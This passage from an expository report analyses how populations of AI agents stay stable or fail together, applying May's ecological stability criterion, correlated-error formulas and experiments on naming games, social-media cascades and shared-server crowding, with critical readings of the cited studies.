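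Adding models therefore helped only up to a point, which depended on the size of the models and the number of rounds. The design also changes two things at once, since each model in a larger group gets less data, which hurts while the text is good and helps once it has become bad. Hodel and West report further checks in which neither the amount of data nor the number of models fully explained the result. They think a model learns more from the text of a model with a different history than from its own. They didn't measure whether the models' errors were correlated, and their index of diversity equals the number of models, even though sixteen models fine-tuned from the same base may still share many mistakes.

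### Training against joint errors

A developer might instead try to train several models so that they don't all fail on the same case. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, work out when this is possible with a single dataset. Suppose a lending model has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant, depending on the data and random choices during training. If three banks train such models on separate datasets, the chance that all three reject her is 0.2³, or 0.8%, but it can be as high as 20% if they share a dataset.

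Sometimes a joint error comes from a gap in the training data. Suppose the applicant belongs to a group that makes up one in a thousand people, and the dataset covers 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance that it includes nobody from her group, in which case none of the models can learn from it how to treat her. With 3,000 people the chance is 5%, and with 5,000 it is 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this no training method can make up for the missing data. Reducing the probability of a joint error to γ may require a dataset whose size grows in proportion to log(1/γ).

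In other cases the mistake depends mainly on random choices in training, such as the starting weights, and then it helps to train again on the same data with new random choices. The proof requires a learning method that is nearly replicable: if it makes the same random choices on two different datasets, its two predictions for the applicant agree with probability at least 1 − ρ. Let q, which must be below one half, be the chance that a single model is wrong about her. Then for all but a share √ρ of possible datasets, the probability that k retrained models are all wrong is at most

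(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q = 10%, ρ = 1% and three models, this is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the dataset hardly affects the prediction, the random choices must determine it, so new random choices give each model a fresh chance to be right. This is why a method chosen for its consistency produces models that differ.

Replicable methods need a great deal of data, and Cohen and colleagues expect that a developer with that much will usually do better to split it and train a separate model on each part. Splitting the data has a drawback, which affected Hodel and West's groups of 16 in their first round. Cohen and colleagues prove their theorems only for programs that give yes-or-no answers, and leave text-generating models and models built on a shared pretrained base to later work.

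## What homogeneity does to stability

Correlated errors determine how many agents start out wrong about the same thing. The agents' responses to one another determine what happens next. May's formula assumes that these responses vary at random, but copies of one model with the same instructions may all respond in nearly the same way. If their responses are identical, the eigenvalues are simple enough to work out by hand.

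### Identical links

Take S agents. Each one damps its own deviation at rate d and feels every other agent's deviation with the same strength μ:

rate of change of yᵢ = −d·yᵢ + μ × (sum of the other agents' deviations).

If all the agents have the same deviation y, the others' deviations add up to (S − 1)y, and the shared deviation changes at the rate

−d + (S − 1)μ.

If the deviations differ but add up to zero, as when half the agents are too cautious and the other half equally too bold, the others' deviations must add up to −yᵢ. Each deviation then changes at the rate

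−d − μ.

Any disturbance consists of an average change and each member's departure from that average, so these two rates are the only eigenvalues. The first applies when all members move together, and the second applies to the S − 1 independent ways they can differ.

When μ is positive, the agents reinforce one another's deviations, and their shared movement is the first to become unstable. It fades only if μ is below d/(S − 1). With d = 1, that limit is about 0.010 for 100 agents and 0.0001 for 10,000. A fully connected random group stays stable with a spread σ of up to 0.10 for 100 agents and 0.01 for 10,000. The limit on μ is lower because identical influences add up, without the partial cancelling that produces the square root in May's limit.

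If each agent reads only k others, k replaces S − 1. Adding agents then doesn't change stability, as long as each agent still reads only k others. This is why the earlier group of a hundred copies, each with ten links of +0.15, had a growth rate of only 0.5.

When μ is negative, the shared movement fades faster than it would in an isolated agent, but differences between members grow if the links are stronger than d. In a fully connected group, this limit doesn't depend on the number of agents. A hundred agents with d = 1 would remain stable with links of −0.9, about ninety times the limit for reinforcing links. Suppose the agents share the work of testing code, and each tests less when it sees the others testing more. If this response is stronger than each agent's tendency to return to its usual effort, small differences grow until a few agents do nearly all the testing. Total testing barely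 changes, as with the earlier controller and its two subagents.

That tolerance depends on continuous adjustment. If the agents update in rounds instead, their shared correction can overshoot, and stability requires d + (S − 1)|μ| to be below 2. With d = 1 and 100 agents, |μ| must again stay below about 0.010, so agents that all correct the same error at once need links as weak as those between agents that all build on it.

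### When a slight majority is enough

In most groups, the links will vary around some average. According to the lecture notes *Lecture 4 Stability of large ecological communities*, adding a table with only a few non-zero eigenvalues to a large random table leaves the random table's eigenvalues roughly where they were and may create a few outliers near the added table's eigenvalues. A table with the same number m in every cell has one non-zero eigenvalue, Sm. So giving the links a mean of m leaves May's disc in place and can add one eigenvalue near Sm − d.

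Baron derives the condition under which this outlier appears. If every agent is linked to every other and the links are independent, the outlier lies outside the disc only if S|m| is greater than σ√S. For 100 agents with d = 1 and σ = 0.05, the disc's rightmost point is at −0.5.

| Mean link (m) | Outlier | Rightmost eigenvalue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −0.5 | stable |
| 0.003 | none | −0.5 | stable |
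| 0.008 | −0.2 | −0.2 | stable, slower return |
| 0.012 | +0.2 | +0.2 | unstable |

In the last row the mean is less than a quarter of the spread, and May's formula still gives 0.5, below its limit of 1. A correlation between the two effects within each pair also moves the outlier. At a mean of 0.009, a correlation of +0.5 shifts the outlier from −0.1 to about +0.04.

If every link has a strength of 0.05 but some reinforce and others correct, a group of 100 becomes unstable when about 60% of its links reinforce, because the mean is then 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.01. In a group of 10,000 with links of 0.005, which has the same disc, 51% is enough. Planting a mistake in the notes of a few hundred agents, as suggested earlier, could therefore miss the problem in a large, densely connected group. With 400 agents the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, and telling 51% from 50%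 would take about 10,000 trials.

The two instabilities also look different. According to Baron, the system oscillates when the disc crosses the stability line, but moves steadily and exponentially away from equilibrium when the outlier crosses it. In the outlier's case, the members largely move together, so a developer watching the group's average would notice this instability much sooner than the other.

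### Replacing half the copies

Developers often propose adding a second model to reduce homogeneity. The same lecture notes give a shortcut for checking whether this helps. If a matrix consists of blocks with one constant in each, its non-zero eigenvalues come from a much smaller matrix with one row per model, so two models need only two rows instead of a hundred.

This example has 100 fully connected agents with d = 1. Each link has strength 0.015 and is positive if the reader builds on a mistake and negative if the reader corrects it. All the rates below follow from the formulas above.

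| Group | Fastest-growing or slowest-fading disturbance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies that build on every mistake | everyone together | +0.485 |
| 50 of each model; each builds on its own kind's mistakes and corrects the other's | the two models move apart | +0.485 |
| 50 of each model; each builds on its own kind's mistakes and ignores the other's | each model separately | −0.265 |
| 50 copies that build on every mistake and 50 that correct every mistake | differences among the correctors | −0.985 |

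In the second row, the new model replaces a shared drift with a split into two camps, and the split grows exactly as fast as the drift did. An outsider who looked only at the group's average position would see an improvement. The last group is so stable because half its members discount everyone's notes, including those of their own kind. Prompts might make half the copies of a single model do the same, if they really change how the copies respond. A second model might not, if it is lenient towards its own kind. The experiments on shared errors give some reason to expect such leniency, since judges in them overrated models from their own company.

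### Five models that adapt to one another

Nagaraj's August 2026 preprint applies a related calculation to models that keep adapting during use. Each model's state returns to its resting point at a rate α. A coupling of strength γ also pushes each model's state by the gap between a shared target and a weighted average of the other models' states, with weights that sum to one. When that average is above the target, the coupling pushes the model's state down, so every link in the interaction matrix is zero or negative.

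As with identical negative links, the shared movement always fades, here at the rate α + γ. Only the differences can be unstable, and they grow when γ exceeds α divided by the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue of the table of weights. With α = 0.10, the limits on γ for groups of five are as follows.

| Network | Who affects whom | Most negative eigenvalue | Limit on γ | Limit in simulation |
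|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | every model affects every other | −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.404 |
| Ring | each model affects its two neighbours | −0.81 | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| Star | one hub and four spokes affect each other | −1 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

Full connection tolerates the most coupling because the models' influences largely cancel. The weights add up to one, so each link in the complete network has a strength of only γ/4. When the deviations add up to zero, the models on one side offset most of the influence of those on the other, and each model receives a push of only γ/4 away from the average. That push exceeds the damping of 0.10 once γ passes 0.40. In the star, nothing cancels if the hub moves up and the spokes move down, so each spoke is pushed down and the hub is pushed up with the full strength γ. A ring of five comes close to alternating up and down, but with an odd number two neighbours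 must end up on the same side. A ring of six could alternate perfectly, and its limit would fall to 0.10.

This ranking depends on the sign of the coupling. If the models instead reinforced one another's deviations, the shared movement would grow once γ passed 0.10 in all three networks, because the weights add up to one, so full connection would offer no advantage. The sign is easy to get wrong. Nagaraj reports that an earlier version of his theorem had the wrong sign and placed the instability in the shared movement.

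His verbal description of the coupling also differs from his equation. He says each model is pulled towards an average of the target and the other models, but in his equation a model is pushed down when the others are too high. A pull towards the others' average would shrink the differences between models without affecting the movement they share, so it could not destabilise these models at any strength. Before using the ranking, a developer would have to find out which of these responses the real models show.

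Nagaraj acknowledges limits to his model beyond the earlier caveat that the state can't represent all of an AI model's weights. The equations omit the gradient of the AI model's actual task. They also assume that every AI model has the same α and returns equally fast in every direction, which real training landscapes don't allow. Nobody can read α off a deployed model, so a developer would have to estimate it near one operating point and trust the estimate only there. Nagaraj considers the limits on γ more robust than his other results because they don't depend on how many parameters the state contains.

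### Common shocks without coupling

Members of a group can also fail together when they have no influence on one another. For example, 1,000 agents that never read one another's notes might all use the same file from a supplier, and all misread it when the supplier changes the date format. Their interaction matrix has −d on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so the population passes May's test at any size, but it still fails all at once, as the maize crop did.

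Nagaraj's last simulation comes close to this case. He gave ten uncoupled models the same small hidden drift and measured each model's displacement as half the square of its distance from its resting point. Each model had a monitor that would raise an alarm at twice the normal level, and a joint monitor would raise one at 1.5 times the normal total. The drift raised the average level to about 1.66 times normal, so only the joint monitor raised an alarm.

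Nagaraj presents this as a danger that checks on individual models can't detect, but much of the result comes from the choice of thresholds. If the individual monitors had also used 1.5 times the normal level, nine of the ten would have raised the alarm. The better argument for joint monitoring is that averaging reduces independent noise. In this simulation, the drift shifts each model by about 0.84 standard deviations of its usual fluctuation along each dimension. The average of the ten models shifts just as far but fluctuates much less, so its shift is 2.6 standard deviations and far easier to see.

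An eigenvalue calculation could not have revealed the drift in either case. The drift moves the resting point but does not change the speed of return, so every eigenvalue is −0.10 with or without it.

### How many independent members a group contains

Much of the benefit of averaging disappears when the members' errors are correlated. The earlier formula for correlated forecasters measures how much is left, and it follows from the variance of an average. Suppose N members each have errors with variance s², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has N terms of s² and N(N − 1) terms of ρs². Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

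s² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ÷ N.

An average of n independent members would have variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent members,

n = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, ten members count as 2.7 independent ones, 100 members as 3.26 and 1,000 members as 3.33. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so adding members beyond the first few dozen achieves almost nothing. Halving ρ to 0.15 would raise the effective number for 1,000 members to 6.6. Even a correlation of 0.01, which few of the studies of shared errors could have distinguished from zero, reduces 1,000 members to 91.

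The formula describes only how reliable an average is, and two groups with the same effective number can differ in how often all their agents fail at once. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 agents, each agent fails on 10% of cases, and any two agents' failures have a correlation of 0.3. The effective number is then 3.3 in both groups. In the first group, a common shock makes every agent fail on 3.2% of cases, and otherwise each agent fails independently 7% of the time. In the second, 27% of cases are hard, each agent fails independently on 37% of those, and no agent fails on the rest. A majority vote in the first group is wrong on 3.2% of cases. In the second it is practically never wrong, because about 630 agents get even the hard cases right. A developer who wants to know how often everything fails at once therefore has to measure that directly.

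### Shocks and coupling together

Correlation and coupling both increase the movement of the group's average, but in different ways. Correlation makes the disturbances push the average harder, and reinforcement makes it return more slowly. Suppose fresh errors arrive all the time, with variance s² per unit of time for each agent and correlation ρ between agents. With identical links, the average of S agents then fluctuates around equilibrium with variance

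s² × [1 + (S − 1)ρ] ÷ {2S × [d − (S − 1)μ]}.

The correlation appears only in the top half and the coupling only in the bottom half. For 100 agents with d = 1 and s = 1, the typical size of the fluctuations is:

| | No links | Reinforcing links of 0.009 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Errors correlated at 0.3 | 0.39 | 1.19 |

All four groups are stable, but the links alone triple the fluctuations, the correlation alone makes them more than five times as large, and the two together make them about 17 times as large. Independent errors mostly produce differences between agents, which identical positive links damp slightly. A common shock goes entirely into the agents' shared movement, which these links damp least. Copies are prone to both problems because they tend to make the same mistakes and respond to them in the same way. Fluctuations that large may also take the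 group outside the range where the linear approximation holds, and then the eigenvalues no longer guarantee a return to equilibrium.

Common shocks and errors that spread between agents need different remedies. Cutting the links between agents does nothing to fix a date format they all misread, and adding a model with different errors does little to stop a false claim that every agent repeats from a shared file. A developer can tell the two problems apart by running some agents that receive the same inputs but can't read other agents' notes. If these agents make the error at the same time as the others, the cause is a common shock. If they don't make it, the error is spreading through the links.

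### Different speeds

Copies that run on the same kind of hardware also tend to respond at about the same speed. In *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems*, Bradley Duthie examined what a system gains if its parts respond at different speeds. The effect was small in the simulations described earlier. Duthie also ran a larger set, with one million fully connected random systems at each size and σ = 0.4, and tested each system once with all speeds equal to 1 and once with speeds drawn uniformly from between 0 and 2.

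| Parts | Stable systems per million, equal speeds | Stable systems per million, varied speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 615,976 | 615,069 |
| 20 | 7,399 | 16,493 |
| 25 | 36 | 383 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 |

In systems with 25 parts, variation in speed makes stability ten times as common, yet over 99.9% of systems remain unstable. The variation destabilised 33 of the 36 systems that were stable with equal speeds and stabilised 380 others. Duthie therefore writes that variation in speed is "not stabilising per se". Earlier mathematical work that Duthie cites shows that the benefit fades in very large systems when σ√(SC) stays the same.

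Speeds chosen for a particular system can improve stability much more than random ones. Duthie used a search method modelled on natural selection to find combinations of speeds that raised the chance of stability by up to four orders of magnitude. A developer might find it easier to adjust the speeds of 25 agents than the 600 links between them, although the search requires information about those links. In ecology, variety in speed brought no gain once every species also had to have a positive abundance. That restriction matters less for agents if the state variable is an opinion or a bias, which can be negative.

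Varied speeds do not help copies that reinforce one another. In Duthie's simulations of systems with only positive links, exactly as many were stable with varied speeds as with equal ones, at every size. If such a group is unstable, it has a pattern of upward deviations in which the pushes each agent receives outweigh its own damping. Each agent then moves further up, and its speed affects only how fast. Speeds also make no difference with identical negative links, provided that agents adjust continuously, because identical links form a symmetric table and changing the speeds never changes the signs of such a table's eigenvalues. Copies with identical links therefore lose no stability by having identical speeds. That loss occurs only among agents whose links vary and are not symmetric.

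Timing also matters when agents act in rounds. The seven agents correcting a shared plan overshot only when they all acted at once. Copies that receive the same alert and take equally long to answer it are likely to act at once, but a developer can prevent this by making each copy wait a different length of time.

Some kinds of variety reduce stability. In Baron's version of May's criterion, a network is less stable when some members have many more links than others. Suppose 1,000 agents have 100 links each, and the strengths of those links have a spread of 0.09. The left side of May's criterion is then 0.9, below the limit of 1. If half the agents have 40 links and the other half 160, the average is still 100, but the left side rises to about 1.05 and the group becomes unstable. A developer should therefore want one kind of homogeneity, in which every copy has the same number of links.

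### Whether likeness makes repair easier

A defender of uniform populations could reply that likeness also makes a group easier to understand and repair, and the mathematics supports part of this argument. Two numbers, d and μ, describe a group with identical links, whereas a random group of 100 has 9,900 separate links. An unstable group of reinforcing copies also has only one growing disturbance, the shared one. A random group whose disc extends similarly far past the stability line (σ√S = 1.5, with d = 1) has about 11, and their patterns depend on the details of the table.

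A group of copies is also simple to control. In the group of 100 copies with links of 0.015, the shared error grows at a rate of 0.485. A supervisor that watches only the average and pushes every agent back with a strength of 0.5 makes the rate slightly negative, and the whole group recovers. The random group has no such single correction. If the fault lies in the model itself, the developer can find it by studying one copy and fix every copy by changing one set of weights or one prompt.

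But someone has to notice the fault first, and that is harder when the agents are alike. Suppose two agents each misread 10% of instructions. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them is wrong on 18% of instructions, and they disagree each time. If they always misread the same instructions in the same way, they never disagree. Disagreement is the easiest sign of error for a group to detect, and copies disagree less in the cases where all of them are wrong.

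At a growth rate of 0.485, the shared error doubles about every 1.4 units of time. If a fix takes ten units to find and install, and nothing else stops the error first, the error will have grown more than a hundredfold. The supervisor avoids that delay only if it can detect the error, and it may fail to detect it if it is another copy of the same model reading the same notes.

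## How AI systems affect one another

The last section's calculations treated each link as a single fixed number. Real AI systems influence one another through channels such as messages, shared files and markets. The channel determines how strong a link can be, how quickly it can appear and how many agents it can reach.

In a lake, species affect one another mostly by eating, competing and helping. A pike can eat only the perch it meets, and it stops eating once it is full. It also uses most of the energy in its food to stay alive, so only a small part becomes new pike. These limits cap how strongly one species can affect another. New links between species form slowly, because a species has to arrive in the lake or change its diet.

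AI agents affect one another in other ways:

| Channel | How one agent affects another | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The recipient reads a text and acts on it | The recipient's instructions and how much it can read |
| Shared memory | An agent leaves a note that others read later | Access, and how long the note lasts |
| Shared tools | An agent changes a program that others run | Permissions and tests |
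| Markets | Trades move a price that everyone sees | The money each agent can spend |
| Scarce resources | One agent's use leaves less for the others | The capacity of the resource |

The last channel is the most like ecology, since agents waiting for a busy server compete much as perch do for food. Messages and notes work differently because reading doesn't use them up, and writing a note takes the same effort whether one agent reads it or ten thousand do. A developer can open a file to every agent by changing one permission, so connectance can jump from near zero to one within seconds. If that happens during a disturbance, May's assumption that the rules stay fixed no longer holds.

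May's formula assumes that links are independent, which also fails when everyone reads the same note. Suppose 100 agents with self-regulation of 1 post to a board that all of them read, and they tend to build on some authors' mistakes and correct others'. If each author has the same influence on every reader, the shared error grows at a rate of about the sum of the 100 influences minus 1, so the group is unstable when the sum exceeds 1. That sum depends on which authors are on the board. If the influences average zero across authors with a standard deviation of 0.15, May's formula gives 0.15 × √100 = 1.5, which is above 1 and so predicts instability. But the sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and it exceeds 1 in only about a quarter of such groups. With a standard deviation of 0.09, the formula predicts stability, yet about 13% of the groups are unstable.

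The effect of a message also depends on its content. An agent might correct another agent's wrong date but build on its wrong formula, so one number can't describe the link between them for every kind of error. Finally, May's method assumes that the effect of a small deviation is proportional to its size. Several research groups have measured how language models respond to one another, mostly in simple games, and some of the responses are far from proportional.

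### Eigenvalues from a word game

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) introduced language models into the naming game, in which a population must agree on a shared word through chance meetings. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* uses a two-word version. In each meeting, two agents each choose a word without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers the words that it and its partners chose in its last five meetings, and nobody tells it that it belongs to a population.

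For each of the 1,365 possible memory states, the researchers obtained a language model's probability of choosing each word, then ran the game from the stored probabilities. They did this for 11 pairs of words with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. All four models were well behind the frontier by late 2026. The results closely matched those from live models where the researchers compared them.

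If xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, then in a very large population

rate of change of xₖ = −xₖ + sum over all i and j of xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j),

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The products xᵢxⱼ make this equation non-linear. It nearly always has two main fixed points, one where every memory contains only the first word and one where every memory contains only the second.

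Near such a fixed point, almost every meeting involves at least one agent with the consensus memory, n. The researchers could therefore ignore meetings between two dissenters, which leaves a linear system. The shares must add up to one, so they dropped the share of state n and kept the other 1,364. Their interaction matrix, called the reduced Jacobian, has the entries

Jᵢⱼ = −δᵢⱼ + 2[Tᵢ(j, n) − Tᵢ(n, n)].

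Here δᵢⱼ, which is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, accounts for agents leaving their old memory state. Tᵢ(j, n) is the chance that an agent ends up in state i after agents in states j and n meet, averaged over the two participants. The factor of 2 appears because each meeting changes two memories.

The sign of the largest eigenvalue depends on whether each dissenting word leads to more than one new dissenting word on average. In a simpler game, agents remember only the last five words they heard, and an agent with one dissenting word in its memory repeats that word with probability q. The word stays in memory for five meetings, so it leads to 5q new dissenting words on average. That average is 0.5 when q is 10%, so dissent dies out, and 1.5 when q is 30%, so dissent spreads.

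The full calculation gave very different results for different models:

| Model and words | Largest eigenvalue at consensus on the first word | At consensus on the second word | Large, fully mixed populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, he/she | −0.830 | −0.574 | Settle on "she", though both are stable |
| Llama, American/Mexican | +0.297 | −0.294 | Settle on "Mexican" |
| Llama, less/more | +0.207 | +0.169 | Never settle |

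With GPT-4o and Phi-4, both fixed points were stable for all 11 pairs. In those cases the eigenvalues don't determine which word will win, because that depends on where the population starts.

This is the nearest thing to a measured version of May's analysis for language models. Its matrix has one row per memory state, so its eigenvalues don't depend on the number of agents. In this game, adding agents therefore doesn't make the population less stable in the way May's formula predicts, and the outcome becomes more predictable. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

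### Chance and bias

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains why chance matters less in larger groups. In his model, each agent has a degree of belief in each possible word. A speaker draws a word at random according to its beliefs, and the listener's beliefs move a fraction α of the way towards that word. If α is 0.2 and a listener is undecided between two words, hearing one of them raises that word's probability from 50% to 60%. The listener is now slightly more likely to repeat the word, even if the speaker had no preference.

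On average, these exchanges don't move the population's shared belief in either direction. In May's terms, the eigenvalue for this belief is zero, so deviations tend neither to shrink nor to grow. But random changes still add up until all the agents agree. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a neutral gene can spread through a population by chance. Each exchange shifts the average belief less in a larger group, so the number of exchanges needed for agreement grows with the square of the number of agents.

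A slight bias changes the outcome. Suppose each speaker's odds of saying one of two words are higher by a factor of e^h. With N agents and m words in each message, the probability that the favoured word wins is approximately

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−mNh/α)).

For h = 0.01, α = 0.2 and one word per message, the favoured word wins about 60% of the time among 8 agents, 99% among 100, and practically always among 800. Tanaka's GPT-4o agents showed the same pattern when choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". Groups of 8 ended on either word, while groups of 800 consistently ended on "Cat".

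He also tested the theory on groups of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents choosing among three labels. The time to agreement grew roughly with the square of group size, as predicted. Tanaka estimated α from the same experiments, so the match in how agreement time grows with group size is better evidence for the theory than the match in overall speed. In this model, adding agents makes a small shared bias nearly certain to determine the group's choice, rather than averaging it out.

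### Who meets whom

Both studies let any agent meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same stored probabilities as the study of group size but put 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks. In one network, every agent could meet every other. In another, each agent had exactly four neighbours. A third had hubs. With 10,000 agents, the hubs had up to about 100 links, while half the agents had only four or five.

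Agreement was usually slower when each model had fewer neighbours. With QwQ, the network with four neighbours each took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as the fully connected one, depending on the words. The network with 16 neighbours each never took more than 1.8 times as long. Llama didn't follow this pattern, and for three pairs of words it reached agreement faster with fewer neighbours.

In a few cases, the network changed the result itself. When 100,000 agents using GPT-4o's probabilities chose between "he" and "she", they always settled on "she" when fully connected and on "he" when each had four neighbours. Llama populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on "old" or "young" when fully connected, but always did when each agent had four neighbours. That agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, so it depended on agents meeting the same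 partners repeatedly. A formula that contains only the average number of links can't represent this.

Passaro and colleagues also tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an established word. These agents always say the other word. In the network with hubs, the median was 3% of the population if the stubborn agents occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest links. A negative eigenvalue can't rule out such a reversal, because the stubborn agents keep saying the other word, whereas May's disturbance happens once and then ends.

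The eigenvalues do match another of their results. Most of Llama's less favoured words had a positive eigenvalue at consensus, and for six of nine pairs, between 1 and 32 stubborn agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn consensus on the less favoured word. For "short" and "tall", however, the two studies' results conflict. Consensus on "short" has an eigenvalue of −0.07 and should be stable, yet populations that started there abandoned it even without stubborn agents. This may be because the calculation assumes that an agent whose memory contains only "short" will never say "tall". If 10,000 agents occasionally do, the combined effect could be more than a small disturbance.

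### How many contacts, and what they share

The agents in these games saw only their own recent meetings. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied agents that can see how many of their contacts have done something. Each of 1,000 agents running the small model Mistral 7B decided whether to share a political post. The prompt described a social media user trying to maximise engagement, and gave the number of accounts the user follows and how many of them supported the post.

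How often an agent shared a post depended on more than the fraction of its contacts that had shared it. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post, an agent shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82% of the time, and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

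These responses don't fit an interaction matrix. The effect of one more contact depends on how many others have already shared, so the influences on an agent don't add up. For most agents, a few sharing contacts have almost no effect, but a few more can make sharing very likely. A calculation based on small disturbances could therefore miss a cascade that a larger group of initial sharers would set off. In networks with hubs, between 5.6% and 14.7% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the population. Agents also couldn't take back a post, so the number of sharers had no self-regulation and could never return to its starting value.

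The behaviour was still predictable. Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharers, then put the measured responses into a standard theory of cascades. The theory predicted the size and tipping points of most cascades well, although two posts spread slightly earlier than expected. When they replaced the measurements with an average response that ignored the number of contacts, the predictions failed, and the errors were larger in networks with more unequal numbers of links. A developer can get useful forecasts without May's random numbers, but has to test agents with the numbers of contacts and the kinds of message they will encounter.

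### Competing for room

Agents that share a scarce resource affect one another even if they exchange no messages. The standard example is the El Farol bar problem, in which people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) summarises the older theory that simple agents with diverse, unrelated strategies tend to keep attendance near capacity, while attendance swings between too high and too low when agents reason alike.

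Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that diversity can also make crowding worse. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. They ran on six small models (124 to 410 million parameters) from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Each model predicted the next round's demand from the recent numbers. Each agent also had a disposition, a separate setting that determined how far it followed or opposed that prediction. In the more sophisticated populations, dispositions changed with experience, and in the most sophisticated one, agents also formed groups with others of similar disposition.

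When the resource had room for fewer than half the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least often. When it had room for more than half, the sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it. Forming groups reduced overload when room was scarce and slightly increased it when room was plentiful. Johnson concludes that whether sophistication helps depends on the ratio of capacity to population.

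This comparison is less informative than it seems because of how agents in the simplest population make their choices. Johnson describes them as identical language models, but each one decides at random whether to access the resource, with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, a ratio that the other agents don't know. By the binomial formula, seven such agents overload the resource between 26% and 36% of the time at every capacity from one to six. The sophisticated agents tend to split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, and demand stays around three or four whatever the capacity. This overloads a resource with room for two and fits within one with room for five. Much of the result therefore seems to come from demand that doesn't adjust to capacity, and a diverse population that did adjust might do well at both low and high capacity.

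Johnson also reports that some agents do very well when the system fails. When there was room for only one agent, those that followed their model's predictions won 84% of the time, while the group overloaded the resource in 92% of rounds. But agents also win by staying away from an overloaded resource, so most of those wins probably came from staying away rather than from getting access. The claim about intelligence in the title of Johnson's paper rests partly on separate work by Mori and colleagues, who according to Johnson found that GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 coordinated worse than the small models in the same game.

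A better-controlled experiment separates the effect of similarity between agents from the effect of communication. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents submitted jobs to two simulated servers. In the main test, nine agents each had one job and one round left. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. All nine read the same record showing that server A had just recovered from a failure, but they couldn't see one another's choices.

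If seven agents choose A and two choose B, the group completes eight jobs. Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, sent nearly every valid request to A and completed about six. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many to B and completed 4.9. Nine agents choosing independently could average 7.4 jobs if each picked A with 74% probability. Agents crowded A without needing to exchange messages, because they had the same evidence and tended to respond to it in the same way.

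Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. In one condition all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other they received different ones. Across the whole experiment, each prompt appeared equally often in both conditions.

| Model | Jobs completed with no number | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
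|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The overall share of requests sent to A was almost the same in the last two columns, so the gain came from varying the inputs within each group. The method isn't reliable for every model, since Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time. Crowding also isn't always harmful, because sending every request to A lost nothing when only six jobs were waiting or when a second round was to come.

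Sharing information about other agents can also synchronise them. When both servers worked normally and 16 agents running GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A first. The ten whose requests failed then all switched to B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. When the agents couldn't see the counts, most of those that A had rejected tried A again, and the group finished sooner. The seven agents fixing a shared plan overcorrected in rounds in the same way.

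### Gradual responses and sudden switches

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested whether a population responds gradually to changes in its incentives. He published his predictions and criteria before running the experiment. Twenty agents running Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions. They received a bonus γ for choosing position 0, the target, and a competing reward of 12g for choosing position 12. Positions near 12 gave somewhat smaller rewards. Agents also received a small reward for choosing the same position as their neighbours.

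The theory predicted that the population's average distance from the target would be proportional to Vg/γ, where V measures how widely the agents spread out. The test was valid only if V stayed above 5.31, a quarter of its value for agents scattered at random. V stayed below that in all 72 runs, with a maximum of 4.85 and a median of zero, because the agents gathered almost entirely at or near one position. All 20 agents went to the target in every run where γ was larger than 12g, but they usually gathered near the competing reward when γ was smaller. With γ = 6 and 12g = 8.4, seven of eight runs ended near the competing reward and one ended almost exactly at the target, although all eight had the same payouts.

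Qian reports that no population he tested met the conditions for this mean-field theory, which describes a group through its averages. Two earlier attempts with a much smaller model failed for other reasons. In one, the reward's effect was too small to detect, and in the other, the agents scattered as if they couldn't read the payouts.

The rewards explain much of the collapse. An agent that can compare two rewards should take the larger, and the extra reward for staying with neighbours discourages spreading out. Qian acknowledges that agents with different goals, or with a reason to explore, might stay as spread out as the theory requires. All the main runs also used a single model.

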